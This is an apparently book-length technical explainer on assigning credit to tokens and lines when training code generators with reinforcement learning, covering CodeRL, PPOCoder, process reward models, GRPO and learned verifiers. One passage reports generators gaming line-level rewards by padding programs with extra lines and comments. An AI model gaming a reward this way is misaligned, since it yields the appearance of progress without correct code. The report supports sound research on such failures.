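In the simplest kind of reinforcement learning, the generator writes a program W with tokens w_1 to w_T for a problem D, and the tests give it a reward r(W). Training then moves the generator's parameters in the direction

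r(W) × Σ_t ∇ log p(w_t | w_1 … w_{t−1}, D)

where p is the generator's probability for a token and ∇ log p is the change to the parameters that makes that token more likely. A positive reward makes every token of the program more likely, and a negative one makes every token less likely. Averaged over many sampled programs, this direction increases the expected reward.

CodeRL also subtracts the reward of a baseline program, W_b. The generator writes the baseline by greedy decoding, always taking the most probable next token. A sampled program therefore counts as good if it gets a higher reward than the baseline for the same problem. If the rewards are equal, the difference is zero and the sampled program has no effect on training.

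### Training the critic

Like CodeRanker, the critic learns from programs that have already been run. According to the README of the released code, Le and colleagues generated about 20 programs per training problem and stopped testing each program as soon as it failed a test. This saves time and does not affect which programs pass, but it can affect the type of failure recorded. For example, a version of `next_perfect_square` that returned `math.isqrt(n) ** 2` would give the wrong answer for 6 and crash for −5, so its label, and therefore its reward, would depend on which input was tested first.

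The human-written solutions in APPS also serve as training examples for the critic, always with the label "passed".

Le and colleagues used two kinds of critic, the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 and a small CodeT5. The paper gives the CodeT5 critic's size as 60 million parameters, but the supplement and the README give it as 220 million. Both critics process the program from left to right, so the hidden state h_t at token t depends only on the problem and the program up to that token. CodeRanker's states also depend on later text, so they could not serve as predictions about an unfinished program.

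A program of T tokens has T hidden states, and the critic has to merge them before it can classify the whole program. It does this by max pooling, which takes the largest value of each coordinate across all tokens. With three tokens and only two coordinates, this might look as follows:

h_1 = (0.2, 1.5), h_2 = (0.9, −0.3), h_3 = (−0.4, 0.1)

h_pool = (0.9, 1.5)

From here the critic computes probabilities as CodeRanker does. In shorter notation, with A and c for the learned weights of the linear layer and softmax for the exponentiating and dividing, the probability of outcome u is

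P(u | W, D) = softmax(A h_pool + c)

With GPT-2, the critic predicted the right outcome for over 75% of programs.

It is hard to judge how impressive this figure is. APPS has an average of 23.2 correct human-written programs per problem. If the critic trained on all of them plus 20 generated programs per problem, more than half of its examples would be human-written programs that pass. Nearly all the failing programs would come from CodeT5, so the critic could do well by distinguishing human code from CodeT5's. That ability would not help in reinforcement learning or sampling, where a model writes every program.

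### From the whole program to one token

Once the critic has been trained, CodeRL skips the pooling and applies the linear layer to each hidden state separately:

v_t = softmax(A h_t + c)

This gives every token its own four probabilities. CodeRL then looks up which outcome u the program actually had when it ran, and keeps only the probability of that outcome, q_t = v_t[u]. The direction of training becomes

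(r(W) − r(W_b)) × Σ_t q_t × ∇ log p(w_t | w_1 … w_{t−1}, D)

Le and colleagues write this with a minus sign, as the gradient of a loss that training lowers. They approximate the average over all possible programs with one sampled program per training step.

Suppose the generator samples C, which fails a test (reward −0.3), and its greedy program is D, which passes (+1.0). The difference in reward is −0.3 − 1.0 = −1.3. Suppose the critic also gives a failed test a probability of 0.3 at each token of the function header and 0.8 at `ceil`. Multiplying each probability by the difference in reward gives the header tokens a weight of −0.39 and `ceil` a weight of −1.04. Training therefore discourages both, but it discourages `ceil`, the mistake, almost three times as strongly.

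Even in this favourable case, the weights do not single out the mistake. Once `ceil` is in the program, failure is likely whatever follows, so a good critic would also give a probability of about 0.8 to the rest of the line, `(math.sqrt(n)) ** 2`, even though those tokens did not make failure more likely. Finding the token at fault would require measuring how much the prediction changes from one token to the next, but CodeRL's formula uses the value of the prediction at each token.

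### An outcome probability is not an expected return

Le and colleagues describe each q_t as an estimate of the return, the reward still to come. A value is usually an expected return, the average of the possible rewards weighted by their probabilities. But q_t is the probability of a single outcome, which CodeRL selects once the program's result is known.

Take a token for which the critic gives these probabilities:

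| Outcome | Probability | Reward | Probability × reward | CodeRL's q_t if this outcome occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compile error | 0.05 | −1.0 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Runtime error | 0.15 | −0.6 | −0.09 | 0.15 |
| Failed test | 0.50 | −0.3 | −0.15 | 0.50 |
| All tests passed | 0.30 | +1.0 | +0.30 | 0.30 |

The expected return is the sum of the fourth column, 0.01. This single number is available before the program runs, and it would be negative for an unpromising start. CodeRL's q_t depends on the test result, and is 0.50 if the program fails a test and 0.30 if it passes. Because q_t is never negative, the difference in reward alone determines whether the program's tokens are encouraged or discouraged, and q_t only determines how that effect is spread over them.

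More accurately, q_t measures how well the critic predicted the result at that point, which is still a reasonable thing to measure. If a program crashes and the critic gave a crash a very high probability from line 3 onwards, line 3 is a sensible place to look for the cause.

The weighting has a cost, however. Imagine that the generator could finish a program many times from the same token, and that the critic's probabilities are exactly right. An outcome u then occurs with probability P(u), and each time it does, CodeRL multiplies the reward by P(u) again. Leaving the baseline aside, the token's average credit is

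Σ_u P(u)² × r(u) instead of Σ_u P(u) × r(u)

Squaring the probabilities favours the most likely outcome. If 70% of completions fail a test and 30% pass, the expected return is 0.7 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.09. CodeRL's average credit uses the squared probabilities, so it is 0.49 × (−0.3) + 0.09 × 1.0 = −0.057. Training would make this token rarer, even though programs that continue from it get a positive reward on average and pass far more often than this generator's programs usually did.

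The baseline can fix this. If the greedy program also fails a test, the failed completions have a difference of zero. Only the passing ones then contribute to the average, which is positive at 0.09 × 1.3 = 0.117. So there is some reason to expect the critic's weights to work better with a baseline.

The formula also gives less weight to outcomes to which the critic assigns a low probability. Suppose the generator writes a correct program for a problem it usually fails, and the critic gives its tokens a 10% chance of passing. If the greedy program fails a test, the difference in reward is +1.3, but the weight on each token is only 0.13. A generator that rarely succeeds has most to learn from these programs. But the lower weight also protects against bad labels, since a good critic would give a low chance of passing to a wrong program that passes a weak test suite.

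### How a wrong program can be reinforced

The more serious problem occurs when both the sampled program and the baseline are wrong. The table shows the weights on two tokens of C for each possible result of the greedy program. The critic probabilities are the same as before (0.3 on the header and 0.8 on `ceil`).

| Greedy program | Difference in reward | Weight on header | Weight on `ceil` |
|---|---|---|---|
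| All tests passed | −1.3 | −0.39 | −1.04 |
| Failed test | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Runtime error | +0.3 | +0.09 | +0.24 |
| Compile error | +0.7 | +0.21 | +0.56 |

In the last two rows C's reward is above the baseline, so training makes all its tokens more likely. The token that makes C wrong gains the most, because q_t is largest where the critic is most confident that the program will fail a test. A critic that is better at spotting the mistake therefore causes training to reinforce the mistake more strongly.

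There is a case for rewarding C, since a program that runs and gives some right answers is better than one that crashes. Le and colleagues graded the failures so that the generator could learn something from problems it never solves. But if C deserves credit for not crashing, that credit should go to the tokens that prevent the crash, such as the check for negative numbers, and q_t contains no information about which tokens those are.

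The formula gives a sensible result in the opposite case. If the generator samples B, which crashes, and the greedy program is C, the difference is −0.3, and the tokens where the critic predicted a crash most strongly are penalized the most. So the critic's weights help when a failing program is worse than the baseline but are misleading when it is better. This generator failed about 98% of the time on the APPS test problems, and at that rate most samples and their baselines both fail. Many of those pairs have a difference of zero. The rest can have a positive or negative difference, and CodeRL's published results do not show how often each occurred.

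*CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same problem in GRPO, which has no critic and uses the group's average reward as its baseline. A wrong solution can get a positive weight because the rest of its group did worse. This can only happen when some wrong solutions get higher rewards than others. If every failure had a reward of 0 and every success a reward of 1, no failure could beat the average. CodeRL also weights tokens unevenly, which concentrates the misplaced credit on the most suspicious tokens.

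### A layer trained on one kind of vector and used on another

The linear layer learns from pooled vectors, but CodeRL applies it to the states of single tokens. Every coordinate of a pooled vector is at least as large as the same coordinate of any token's state in the program, so the layer's weights and offsets adapt to vectors with unusually large entries.

In the small example above, suppose there are only two outcomes, and the critic computes the score for "failed" relative to "passed" by adding the two coordinates and subtracting 2.

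| Vector | Score | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled (0.9, 1.5) | +0.4 | 0.60 |
| Token 1 (0.2, 1.5) | −0.3 | 0.43 |
| Token 2 (0.9, −0.3) | −1.4 | 0.20 |
| Token 3 (−0.4, 0.1) | −2.3 | 0.09 |

The critic predicts that the program will fail, but at every token it predicts that the program will pass. If the program does fail, all three tokens get a weight below one half, only because of the pooling. With max pooling, the token scores need not average to the program's score. They would if the critic averaged the states instead, because the layer is linear.

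Max pooling also leaves most of each token's state unsupervised. A state affects the critic's prediction only through the coordinates where it has the largest value in the program. Each state in GPT-2 small has 768 coordinates, so in a program of 200 tokens each token supplies about four of the pooled values on average, and some may supply none. The loss for that program does not directly train the other coordinates to be meaningful, yet the readout for a single token uses all 768.

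The token values may still be informative. If one coordinate becomes large whenever the program uses an undefined name, the pooled vector keeps that large value, the layer learns to associate it with runtime errors, and the readout at the offending token receives the same large value. Max pooling suits this kind of local evidence fairly well. It seems less suited to mistakes like the one in C, where every part of the line is normal but the line doesn't match the problem.

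The critic's accuracy of over 75% is for predictions about whole programs, made from pooled vectors, so it doesn't establish whether the values for single tokens are accurate. To test those values directly, one could cut programs off at various points and have the generator complete each beginning many times. One would then run the completed programs and compare how often each outcome occurs with the critic's prediction at the cut.

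### What the released code adds

According to the README, Le and colleagues split the work into separate scripts. One generates programs, another runs the tests, and a third applies the critic and saves its predictions and hidden states to a file. The reinforcement learning script then trains the generator on generated and human-written programs in alternating steps. Users can switch on an option to subtract the baseline.

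As described there, the sampled programs and the critic's states are fixed before this last stage begins. The formula assumes that the current generator wrote each program. As training goes on, the stored programs look less like what the generator would now write, so the formula becomes a rougher approximation. However, fixing the programs and states in advance saves compute, because neither the tests nor the critic has to run during training.

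Users have had trouble rebuilding the critic's training data. In the GitHub issue *Critic Training pre-processing steps*, xylankant (2023) reported that samples from the released CodeT5 model often contained no code, only repeated sentences from the problem description. The repository's example programs all looked like proper code, and some problems had fewer than 20. The likeliest explanation is that the examples came from a model already trained on APPS solutions, perhaps with some filtering, but the developers have not answered in the public thread. Filtering would matter because a critic trained only on well-formed programs that fail may not recognise malformed output as a failure. Another user in the thread could not find the code that writes the critic's training file.

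### Did the token values help?

To find out what the critic contributed, Le and colleagues trained the generator with different weights on its tokens and compared the results on the APPS test set. In one alternative to the critic, a token's weight fell linearly with its position in the program.

| Training | pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 2.00% |
| No critic | 1.62% |
| Weight declines linearly with position | 1.64% |
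| Critic, no baseline | 1.36% |
| Critic and baseline | 2.20% |

Three of the four versions made the generator worse. The fourth, which combined the critic with the baseline, improved it by 0.20 percentage points, from 100 to about 110 of 5,000 test problems solved with one attempt each. Another training run from a different random start could plausibly shift the result by as much, so the gain is weak evidence that the method works.

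The comparison with the version that had no critic is more favourable. The critic's version solved 29 more problems, a gain of 0.58 points and an increase of over a third. Something about the critic's particular weights seems to have mattered, beyond the fact that they shrink the updates. The weights lie between 0 and 1, and smaller updates do less damage when the training itself is harmful. But weights that decline from the start of a program to its end also shrink the updates, and they made almost no difference.

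The critic's weights may help for some reason other than locating errors, because they vary between programs as well as within them. The more probability the critic gave to a program's actual outcome, the higher the weights are throughout that program. A useful control would give every token in a program the same weight, the critic's probability for the program as a whole. If this matched the 2.20% result, the values for single tokens would be unnecessary. Shuffling the weights among the tokens of each program would test much the same thing.

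The result without a baseline is the lowest of all. This fits the arithmetic above, where squaring the probabilities pushed down a promising token until a baseline removed the failures. A simpler explanation fits the published figures equally well. Without a baseline, every failing program has a negative weight, so if nearly all samples fail, training consists almost entirely of making programs less likely, with little indication of what to write instead.

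These results also suggest that the sign problem should not be overstated. Updates can reinforce a wrong program's worst tokens only when there is a baseline, and the critic did much better with one. Any harm from those updates was therefore smaller than the baseline's benefit.

Other results in the supplement point to a real but modest effect. On the hardest APPS problems, Le and colleagues found consistent gains for both CodeT5 and the larger GPT-J, and the gains grew with the number of attempts allowed, up to 200. They attribute this to training on the generator's own varied samples. They also ran 200 programs for each test problem and found that the trained generator's programs passed more often and had fewer of the three kinds of failure.

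Without any training on MBPP, the APPS-trained generator solved 60.2% of that benchmark's problems within 80 attempts each before reinforcement learning and 63.0% after it. With 1,000 attempts, it solved 78.4% before and 81.8% after. Copying from APPS is unlikely to explain these results, since only 12.6% of MBPP programs share more than half of their lines with the APPS training data. But earlier stages of training mattered much more than reinforcement learning. In a separate comparison of CodeT5 models trained on MBPP itself, adding next-token prediction to the general training on code raised the share solved in 80 attempts from 34.6% to 46.8%.

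### Critic sampling

CodeRL also uses a critic when the finished generator works on new problems, a procedure Le and colleagues call critic sampling. For this they trained a separate critic, listed in the README, to distinguish only between passing and not passing. The outcome on the hidden tests is unknown at this stage, so the value of a token is the critic's probability that the program will pass. This is closer to the usual meaning of a value, because the probability of passing would equal the expected return if a passing program earned 1 and a failing one 0.

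The procedure begins with ordinary sampling and real execution:

1. The generator writes N programs for the problem.
2. A script runs each of them on the example tests in the problem statement, of which there are about two on average.
3. If at least one program passes, the passing programs go on to refining. If none does, some of the failed ones go on to repair.

In refining, CodeRL tries to improve programs that pass the examples but might still fail the hidden tests. The critic gives a probability of passing at every token of each program. CodeRL cuts the program at the token with the highest probability, discards the rest, and has the generator write new endings. (The algorithm in the conference supplement samples the cut according to the critic's scores.) If F of the N samples passed the examples, each gets N/F new endings, so the total is again N. For example, if 50 of 1,000 samples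 pass, each gets 20 new endings.

Candidate C, for instance, passes the example test on 6, so it goes on to refining. A good critic would give its highest probability somewhere before `ceil`, perhaps just after `return` in the last line, because C is identical to D up to that point. The generator would then have 20 chances to write `(math.isqrt(n) + 1) ** 2` instead. B also passes the example test, but it lacks a check for negative numbers. To fix that, the cut would have to come right after the function header, where the check belongs.

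Le and colleagues show two programs that refining fixed. In one, refining reordered the `elif` branches of a condition. The other was correct but too slow for large inputs, and refining replaced its ending with one fast enough to pass the hidden tests. They found that one round of refining was enough.

Repair is for problems where every program fails the examples. The critic selects the failed program with the highest predicted probability of passing. A second model, trained to correct programs, takes the problem, the selected program and the type of error as input and writes new versions. Because all these programs have already failed a test, the critic's probability can only serve as a guess at how close a program is to a correct one.

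| Procedure on the APPS test set | pass@1000 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 17.78% |
| With refining | 19.36% |
| With refining and repair | 20.98% |

These gains are far larger than the one from training. On 5,000 problems, refining solves about 79 more and repair another 81. But the rows compare unequal amounts of work, because critic sampling writes N programs, tests them, and then writes up to N more, while ordinary sampling stops after the first N. Ordinary sampling with 2,000 programs would be a fairer baseline.

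In published figures, the success rate of ordinary sampling rose from 2.20% with one attempt to 17.78% with a thousand. That is about ten doublings, so each added about 1.6 points on average, the same as the whole gain from refining. The average may not hold for the next doubling, and the new endings take less computation to generate than full programs because their beginnings already exist. Still, extra sampling alone could account for a large part of the improvement.

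A later experiment raises the same doubt about repair. In the master's thesis *Dr. Boot*, van der Vleuten (2023) trained CodeT5 models to correct their own programs using messages from the Python interpreter. This training made the models better at writing programs in one attempt. But on new problems, repair was probably worse than drawing the same number of fresh samples. The method had no critic to pick out promising failures, so CodeRL's version could be better. Either way, a repair has to wait for the first attempt, while fresh samples can all be generated at the same time.

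The example tests are another weak point. Le and colleagues found that far more programs pass the examples than pass the hidden tests, and they warn that refining will often start from wrong programs. They suggest creating more example tests by altering the inputs and outputs of existing ones. van der Vleuten also found faulty example tests in the training part of APPS. These could mislead a repair model that learned from them, though they do not directly affect critic sampling on the test problems. A faulty example test would do more harm than a missing one, because correct programs would fail it and go to repair, and only wrong ones would be kept for refining.

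It is also unclear how much of the improvement from 17.78% to 20.98% is due to the critic. The gain combines the effects of filtering, extra sampling, the repair model and the critic's choices, and only the critic's choices depend on values for tokens. Filtering by example tests needs no critic, and neither does writing new endings for the programs that pass, since those programs could be cut at random or always halfway. Failed programs could also be picked for repair at random. To separate these effects, outsiders would have to write the procedure themselves, because the README still listed the code for critic sampling as forthcoming when the repository was last updated in January 2025.

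## Do values for parts of a program help to train generators?

CodeRL weighted each token by the probability its critic gave to the outcome that occurred. Those weights don't show which token lowered the program's chance of success, and the critic stayed fixed while the generator changed. From 2023 on, researchers tried other ways to assign credit to parts of a program, first with values learned alongside the generator and later with scores for whole lines. Many current training recipes use neither method.

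### How a value head assigns credit

A value head is a small layer that turns the hidden state at each token into a single number, the expected reward. It is a standard part of proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update can move the generator. Shojaee, Jain and colleagues applied PPO to code generation in a system called PPOCoder (*Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2023).

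The value head trains on programs that the generator has just written. Its loss is the squared difference between its prediction at each token and an estimate of the reward still to come. This loss is smallest when the prediction equals the average of those estimates, so the head learns to predict the expected return. In the earlier example, where 70% of completions fail a test and 30% pass, a well-trained value head would give 0.09, while CodeRL's squared probabilities gave −0.057. Because the head keeps training, its predictions can adjust as the generator improves.

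The credit for a token depends on how the value changes when the generator adds it:

δ_t = r_t + γ V_t − V_{t−1}

Here V_t is the value after token t, r_t is any reward received at that token, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose the generator writes candidate C, which fails a test and gets −0.3 at the end. Suppose also that the value is 0.30 up to the last `return` and −0.28 once `math.ceil` follows. With γ = 1, and counting `math.ceil` as one token, the credits are:

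| Token | Value before | Value after | δ for this token | δ for this and all later tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function header | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | −0.60 |
| `math.ceil` | 0.30 | −0.28 | −0.58 | −0.60 |
| Rest of the line | −0.28 | −0.28 | 0 | −0.02 |
| End of program | −0.28 | – | −0.02 | −0.02 |

The fourth column isolates the mistake only if the value head is accurate. The last column relies more on the actual test result and also gives the header negative credit. This averages out over many samples, because the same header sometimes leads to D and then gets positive credit. PPO usually blends the two columns. Shojaee and colleagues add up the later terms in their formula but use only the first in their pseudocode, so it is unclear which kind of credit their experiments used.

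### Four methods from 2023

On the APPS test set, PPOCoder solved 1.74% of problems in one attempt and CodeRL 1.71%, a difference of one or two problems out of 5,000. Without training on MBPP, PPOCoder solved 68.2% of its problems within 80 attempts, compared with CodeRL's 63.0%. Shojaee and colleagues attribute this lead partly to a penalty for drifting from the original model, used in place of CodeRL's continued training on human solutions. They also rewarded programs for resembling a reference solution, so the value head may have contributed little to the difference.

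Comparisons between papers are unreliable here because the results reported for one system, CodeRL, differ by much more than most systems differ from each other. Le and colleagues reported 2.20%, not 1.71%. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) tested the released model in *RLTF* and got 1.30%.

RLTF needs no learned credit for crashes, because it takes the location of an error from the Python interpreter. If the message points to a line, only that line gets the penalty. Timeouts and endless recursion count against the whole program. The penalty is larger per token on a short line, so that its total matches a penalty on the full program. Liu and colleagues added the parts of their reward one at a time:

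| Training signal on APPS | pass@1 | pass@1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Human solutions only | 1.30% | 17.80% |
| Plus a reward for the whole program | 1.37% | 18.31% |
| Plus a penalty on the line with the error | 1.41% | 19.32% |
| Plus credit for the share of tests passed | 1.45% | 19.92% |

The line penalty increased the number of problems solved by only two with one attempt per problem, but by about 50 with a thousand attempts, the largest increase in that column. Sampling fresh programs during training, instead of reusing a fixed set as CodeRL did, raised pass@1 from 1.29% to 1.37%, twice the gain from the line penalty.

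A program can crash on one line because of a mistake elsewhere. Candidate B crashes in its `return` line because it lacks an earlier check for negative numbers. When a program like C runs but gives a wrong answer, the interpreter reports no line. Consistent with this, Liu and colleagues found that RLTF reduced crashes and compile errors more effectively than wrong outputs.

In *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis*, Gorinski, Zimmer and colleagues (2023) tried token scores much like CodeRL's and abandoned them. In preliminary experiments, they trained critics on complete programs and then applied them to the hidden state of each token. The scores did not help and often made training worse, which they attribute to the mismatch between how the critics were trained and how they were used. This supports the doubts about CodeRL's readout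 from pooled vectors.

Their final critic trains along with the generator and gives each program one score, which they subtract from the test reward. With automatically generated tests, they report gains of up to 9.9% over the original model and up to 4.3% over PPO or CodeRL. The design is odd because the critic sees the finished program. A perfect critic would predict every reward exactly, so the differences would all be zero and the generator would stop learning.

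The fourth method values every possible next token, not just the one the generator chose. Yu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *B-Coder*, started from a language model's raw token scores ℓ and set

Q(token) = V + α × (ℓ(token) − largest ℓ)

where Q is the expected reward after adding that token, V is the value of the program so far and α is a scaling constant. The likeliest token starts with the value V and all others start lower. Exponentiating and normalizing Q/α gives back the model's original probabilities, so training begins with a working generator. It then adjusts each Q to agree with the reward and the value one token later. This kind of learning can use human solutions and old samples, which PPO handles badly. Without the special starting point and a cautious update rule, performance fell during training even on the training problems.

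B-Coder reached a 2.30% success rate on APPS when its values were used to pick the best of 256 programs. Yu and colleagues also used those values to rank CodeRL's programs, which raised CodeRL's success rate from 1.29% to 2.04%. Since B-Coder started from CodeRL's released model, about three quarters of its advantage over that model seems to come from choosing among finished programs, and the rest from a better generator.

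### How a line gets a label

Later work mostly scores lines instead of tokens. A process reward model is a learned verifier that judges a program after every line or other step. Its training labels are harder to obtain than labels for finished programs, because an unfinished program usually can't run.

In *Process Supervision-Guided Policy Optimization for Code Generation*, Dai, Wu and colleagues (2024) had the generator complete each unfinished program up to 20 times and ran the results. They labelled the unfinished program +1 if any completion passed all tests, and −1 otherwise. For candidate C, everything up to `return 0` gets +1 if one of the completions ends like D. After C's own last line, the label is almost certainly −1, because a completion could then pass only by defining the function a second time.

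If the beginning of a program can still lead to a correct program, so can every shorter beginning of the same program. Dai and colleagues therefore used binary search to find the first bad line. For an 18-line program, the average length in APPS, the search needs at most five checks, or 100 completions in total, compared with 360 for checking every line.

These labels depend on the generator's ability as well as on the code. If each completion passes with probability p, the beginning gets +1 with probability

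1 − (1 − p)^20

This is 88% when p is 10% but only 18% when p is 1%, so a sound start on a hard problem will usually get −1.

*FunPRM* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) labels each partial program with the share of its completions that pass the tests, which is a noisy estimate of the value when there are few completions. It adjusts these labels so that a model trained on them better predicts the test results of finished programs. It also prompts the generator to organize its code into functions and treats each function as a step, because scoring every line of a long program takes a lot of compute and a single line often means little.

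Another way to label lines is to alter a correct program. In *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a larger model rewrite one line, sometimes changing what it did and sometimes trying to preserve it. They then ran the program with the rest of the code unchanged. Each label takes only one test run, but a negative label only means that the new line doesn't work with the original lines after it. If the rewrite renames a variable, later lines that use the old name crash and the new line is labelled wrong, although a generator could have used the new name from there on.

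### Results of training with line scores

Dai and colleagues used PPO to train two generators of similar size, Qwen2.5-7B and ByteDance's Doubao-Lite. They used the line scores as small extra rewards at the end of each line and as a starting point for the value head. The table shows pass@1 on MBPP and on LiveCodeBench, a collection of 612 competition problems.

| Use of line scores | Qwen, MBPP | Qwen, LiveCodeBench | Doubao, MBPP | Doubao, LiveCodeBench |
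|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (final reward only) | 62.4% | 27.5% | 61.9% | 28.2% |
| Starting point for the value head | 63.1% | 29.6% | 63.3% | 28.2% |
| Reward for each line | 63.4% | 28.5% | 62.1% | 28.9% |
| Both | 65.4% | 30.1% | 63.8% | 29.8% |

Using both gave the best results in all four columns. On LiveCodeBench, the gain was about 16 problems for Qwen and 10 for Doubao. All four rows include a value head, so the experiment measures what line scores add to a value head, but not whether the value head itself helps.

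The gain also depended heavily on which programs the process reward model was trained on. Without line scores, Doubao scored 28.2% on LiveCodeBench. Training the reward model on all the labelled programs lowered this to 26.9%, and two other selections gave 26.9% and 27.8%. Doubao's score rose, to 29.8%, only when the reward model was trained on programs that failed but had a beginning that could still be completed correctly. Dai and colleagues compared the selections on LiveCodeBench itself, so the 29.8% may be somewhat optimistic for new problems.

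The generators also learned to exploit the line scores by writing extra lines, so Dai and colleagues divided the reward by the number of lines. They also gave comments a neutral label, because writing comments is an easier way to get reward than writing correct code. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns of a subtler form of exploitation, in which a process reward model gives high scores to steps that look plausible and the generator becomes less reliable. The book defines the reward for a step as the logarithm of the probability that the step is correct. This logarithm is never above zero, so extra steps could not raise the total reward, but a generator could raise it by writing fewer steps.

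Ye and colleagues report that line rewards clearly beat rewards for whole programs, but their results are mixed. They trained a 770-million-parameter generator and tested it on 100 MBPP problems with extra tests:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 18.0% | 41.6% | 60.3% |
| Whole-program reward model | 20.1% | 39.7% | 57.9% |
| Their version of PPOCoder | 18.5% | 42.4% | 61.9% |
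| Line rewards | 18.7% | 43.0% | 63.8% |

Line rewards did best with many attempts, while the whole-program reward model did best with one. The set is so small that line rewards' lead over PPOCoder at 80 attempts is about two problems. The line model was right on 76% of held-out examples, where always answering "correct" would have scored 56%. Ye and colleagues also used it to select programs for ordinary fine-tuning, without reinforcement learning, and reached 62.2% at 80 attempts, a gain more than half as large as the one from line rewards.

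Newer results give little evidence on whether such values help training. *Domain-Adaptable Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation with Dense Rewards* (2026) describes a version of PPO that gives a reward at every token. It assigns warnings from a linter, a tool that checks code for suspicious patterns, to the tokens that caused them, and spreads test results evenly over the code. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 46.0% on MBPP before this training and 65.3% after it, but the gain could come from the test results alone.

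Zhang and colleagues compared scores for steps with scores for whole programs, but only for choosing among eight candidates. With OpenAI's o4-mini as the generator, a whole-program model reached 79.4% on 131 LiveCodeBench problems, a line-based model reached 78.1%, and their function-based model reached 80.9%. Their model still reached 80.1% without the division into functions, so that division accounts for a difference of about one problem.

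### Why many recipes have no value network

In large-scale PPO the value head usually sits on a separate network, which according to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) is typically as large as the generator. GRPO, which Venkatkrishna and colleagues used to train their verifier, removes that network. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced the method. Within a group of programs for one problem, each program's advantage is

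A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation

with the mean and standard deviation taken over the rewards in the group. Suppose two of eight candidates pass, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. A passing candidate gets 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and a failing one gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. Every token of a candidate receives the same number.

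| Candidates passing, of 8 | Advantage if passing | Advantage if failing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, lists lower memory use as a main benefit of GRPO, since training has to hold two copies of the model instead of three. However, GRPO usually needs many more samples per problem. *Beyond Binary* (2026) describes GRPO and its variants with pass-or-fail rewards as the mainstream approach for code. Using a group average also avoids the hard problem of predicting from half a program whether the whole will pass.

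Even when every token in a program gets the same advantage, sampling several programs can be enough to locate a mistake. Suppose the group consists of two copies of D and six of C, which are identical up to the last `return`. If every token counts equally, the advantages cancel on the shared tokens, because 2 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58 is zero apart from rounding. Where the programs differ, D's continuation becomes more likely and `math.ceil` less likely.

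Step rewards can be used without a value network. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes a version of GRPO in which a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards for the steps that follow it.

### The case for and against finer credit

The argument for finer credit is strongest for long programs. Cancellation works only while candidates share the same text, and real candidates soon differ in variable names or the order of their statements. After that, a correct line in a failing program gets the same −0.58 as the bug. Dai and colleagues found gains from line scores only for responses longer than about 100 tokens. For shorter responses, the effect was neutral or slightly negative.

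A second argument for line scores is that they could distinguish between failed programs on hard problems. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out that GRPO learns nothing from the tests when all candidates in a group fail. If the generator succeeds 2% of the time, this happens in 85% of groups of eight and 27% of groups of 64. But the labels for line scores come from the same generator. If it never completes a partial program successfully, every line is labelled −1, and line scores can help only if the process reward model can apply what it learned from easier problems.

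Another remedy, which takes less compute, is to reward partial success on the tests. *Beyond Binary* studies this as an alternative to learned rewards. But like CodeRL's graded rewards, it can reinforce wrong programs. If the reward is the share of tests passed, and programs A, B and C in a group earn 0, 0.75 and 0.5, training would reinforce both B and C, though both fail some tests.

Step scores are also less necessary in code than in mathematics, where a solution can reach the right number by faulty reasoning. Dai and colleagues argue that a wrong program is unlikely to pass several tests, so they see line scores mainly as a way to help the generator explore. That argument is somewhat less convincing when the tests are weak.

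The evidence suggests that line scores help modestly in longer programs, and that token values read out of a classifier trained on whole programs help very little. The benefit from line scores may shrink in a comparison with equal compute, because labelling takes up to 100 completions per program, and a run with only a final reward could use that compute to generate more samples. It could also fine-tune the model on the successful samples. Van der Vleuten found that fine-tuning a model on its own correct programs, with no credit for individual tokens or lines, consistently beat ordinary fine-tuning.

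## How well do learned verifiers pick the right program from many samples?

A learned verifier can also be useful after the generator is trained, for choosing among finished programs. In *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, Orlanski and colleagues compared learned verifiers, tests and simple voting on the same candidate programs. They measured how often each method chose a correct program and how many programs it could process per second.

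### Verifiers, votes and tests on the same candidates

Orlanski and colleagues trained two verifiers, one with 500 million parameters and one with 1.5 billion. A 7-billion-parameter generator wrote 128 candidates for each training problem. The problems came from CodeContests, a collection of competition problems, and GSM8K, the school mathematics problems of Cobbe and colleagues, which the generator answered with short Python programs. The verifiers were trained with the Bradley–Terry method on up to six pairs of candidates per problem. Each pair needed a correct candidate, and only 36% of the CodeContests training problems had one.

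The same generator then wrote 128 candidates for each test problem. The percentages below are best-of-64 accuracy, and the speeds are for CodeContests. Majority vote chooses the program whose text occurs most often after a formatter standardizes the layout.

| Method | CodeContests | Programs per second | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2.55% | 64,778 | 84.21% | 66.36% |
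| 500M verifier | 5.33% | 52 | 79.31% | 66.04% |
| 1.5B verifier | 6.34% | 23 | 81.37% | 69.70% |
| One test, then vote | 15.72% | 132 | 87.62% | 76.07% |
| Ten tests, then vote | 17.12% | 121 | 92.46% | 86.06% |
| Ten tests, then 1.5B verifier | 18.06% | 66 | 90.05% | 86.57% |
| All tests | 20.69% | 3 | 95.97% | 90.04% |

On CodeContests, the larger verifier alone solved less than a third of the problems that a perfect choice among the samples would have solved. Running a single test and then voting solved more than twice as many problems as the verifier and was almost six times as fast. The verifier's GPU and the 64 processor cores used for the tests cost about the same per hour, so the difference in speed is roughly the difference in cost.

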